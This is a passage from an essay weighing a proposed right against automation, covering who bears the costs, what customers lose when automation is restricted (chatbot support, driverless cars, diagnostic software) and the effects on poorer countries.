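McGaughey is still right that governments have more control over unemployment than they usually admit. But that control weakens the case for a right against automation. If a government can keep everyone employed whatever technology arrives, workers need a full-employment policy and have little reason to keep machines out. He proposes votes for workers in company decisions, universal social security, and guaranteed work paid for by taxes on corporate owners.

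If he is wrong and the new jobs don't come, a right to keep the old ones looks more attractive. It would also become very expensive, because machines that leave people no other work would do most things far more cheaply than people.

### Who would pay

In 1589 William Lee invented a knitting machine, and Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared for the stocking workers. If her refusal slowed mechanisation, everyone who bought stockings paid for it. In the insurer's case, protecting 200 handlers would cost 8 million a year, or 20 for each of 400,000 policyholders. Few customers would notice that increase alone, but they would if banks, shops, schools and clinics all had the same duty. A poor household would pay as much extra for its policy as a rich one. Public jobs funded by a progressive income tax would spread the cost more fairly.

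Restricting automation can harm customers in ways other than higher prices. When the Indian company Dukaan replaced 90 percent of its support staff, 23 people, with a chatbot, the average wait for a first answer fell from 1 minute 44 seconds to almost nothing. That gain is small beside 23 lost jobs, but it would be large if the service were medical advice and the alternative were no doctor at all. People who can afford a human professional would lose little from a rule that reserved the work for humans, while those who can't might go without. Estlund notes that worries about road safety, justified or not, may delay driverless cars and so keep drivers in work for longer. If the cars crashed less often than human drivers, people would die because of that delay.

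Self-service tills are a weaker example of a lost benefit. Bhorat doubts that South African shoppers lost much without them, since the tills bring theft and bottlenecks and make customers do the cashier's work. In a country with very high unemployment, a cashier's wage may also support several people who shop at the same supermarket.

A right against automation could help or hurt poorer countries. If a rich country made it hard to automate, companies might move work to countries with lower wages, creating jobs there. Automation has the opposite effect, and Estlund cites the economist Dani Rodrik's warning that some countries are losing industrial jobs before they have become rich enough to do without them. But those countries also have the fewest doctors, teachers and lawyers, so cheap AI services could help them most. A right that bound only employers in Germany or France would not stop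 a clinic in Malawi from using a diagnostic program, but a similar right in Malawi might, and it would protect a small number of professionals at the expense of patients who have never seen a doctor.
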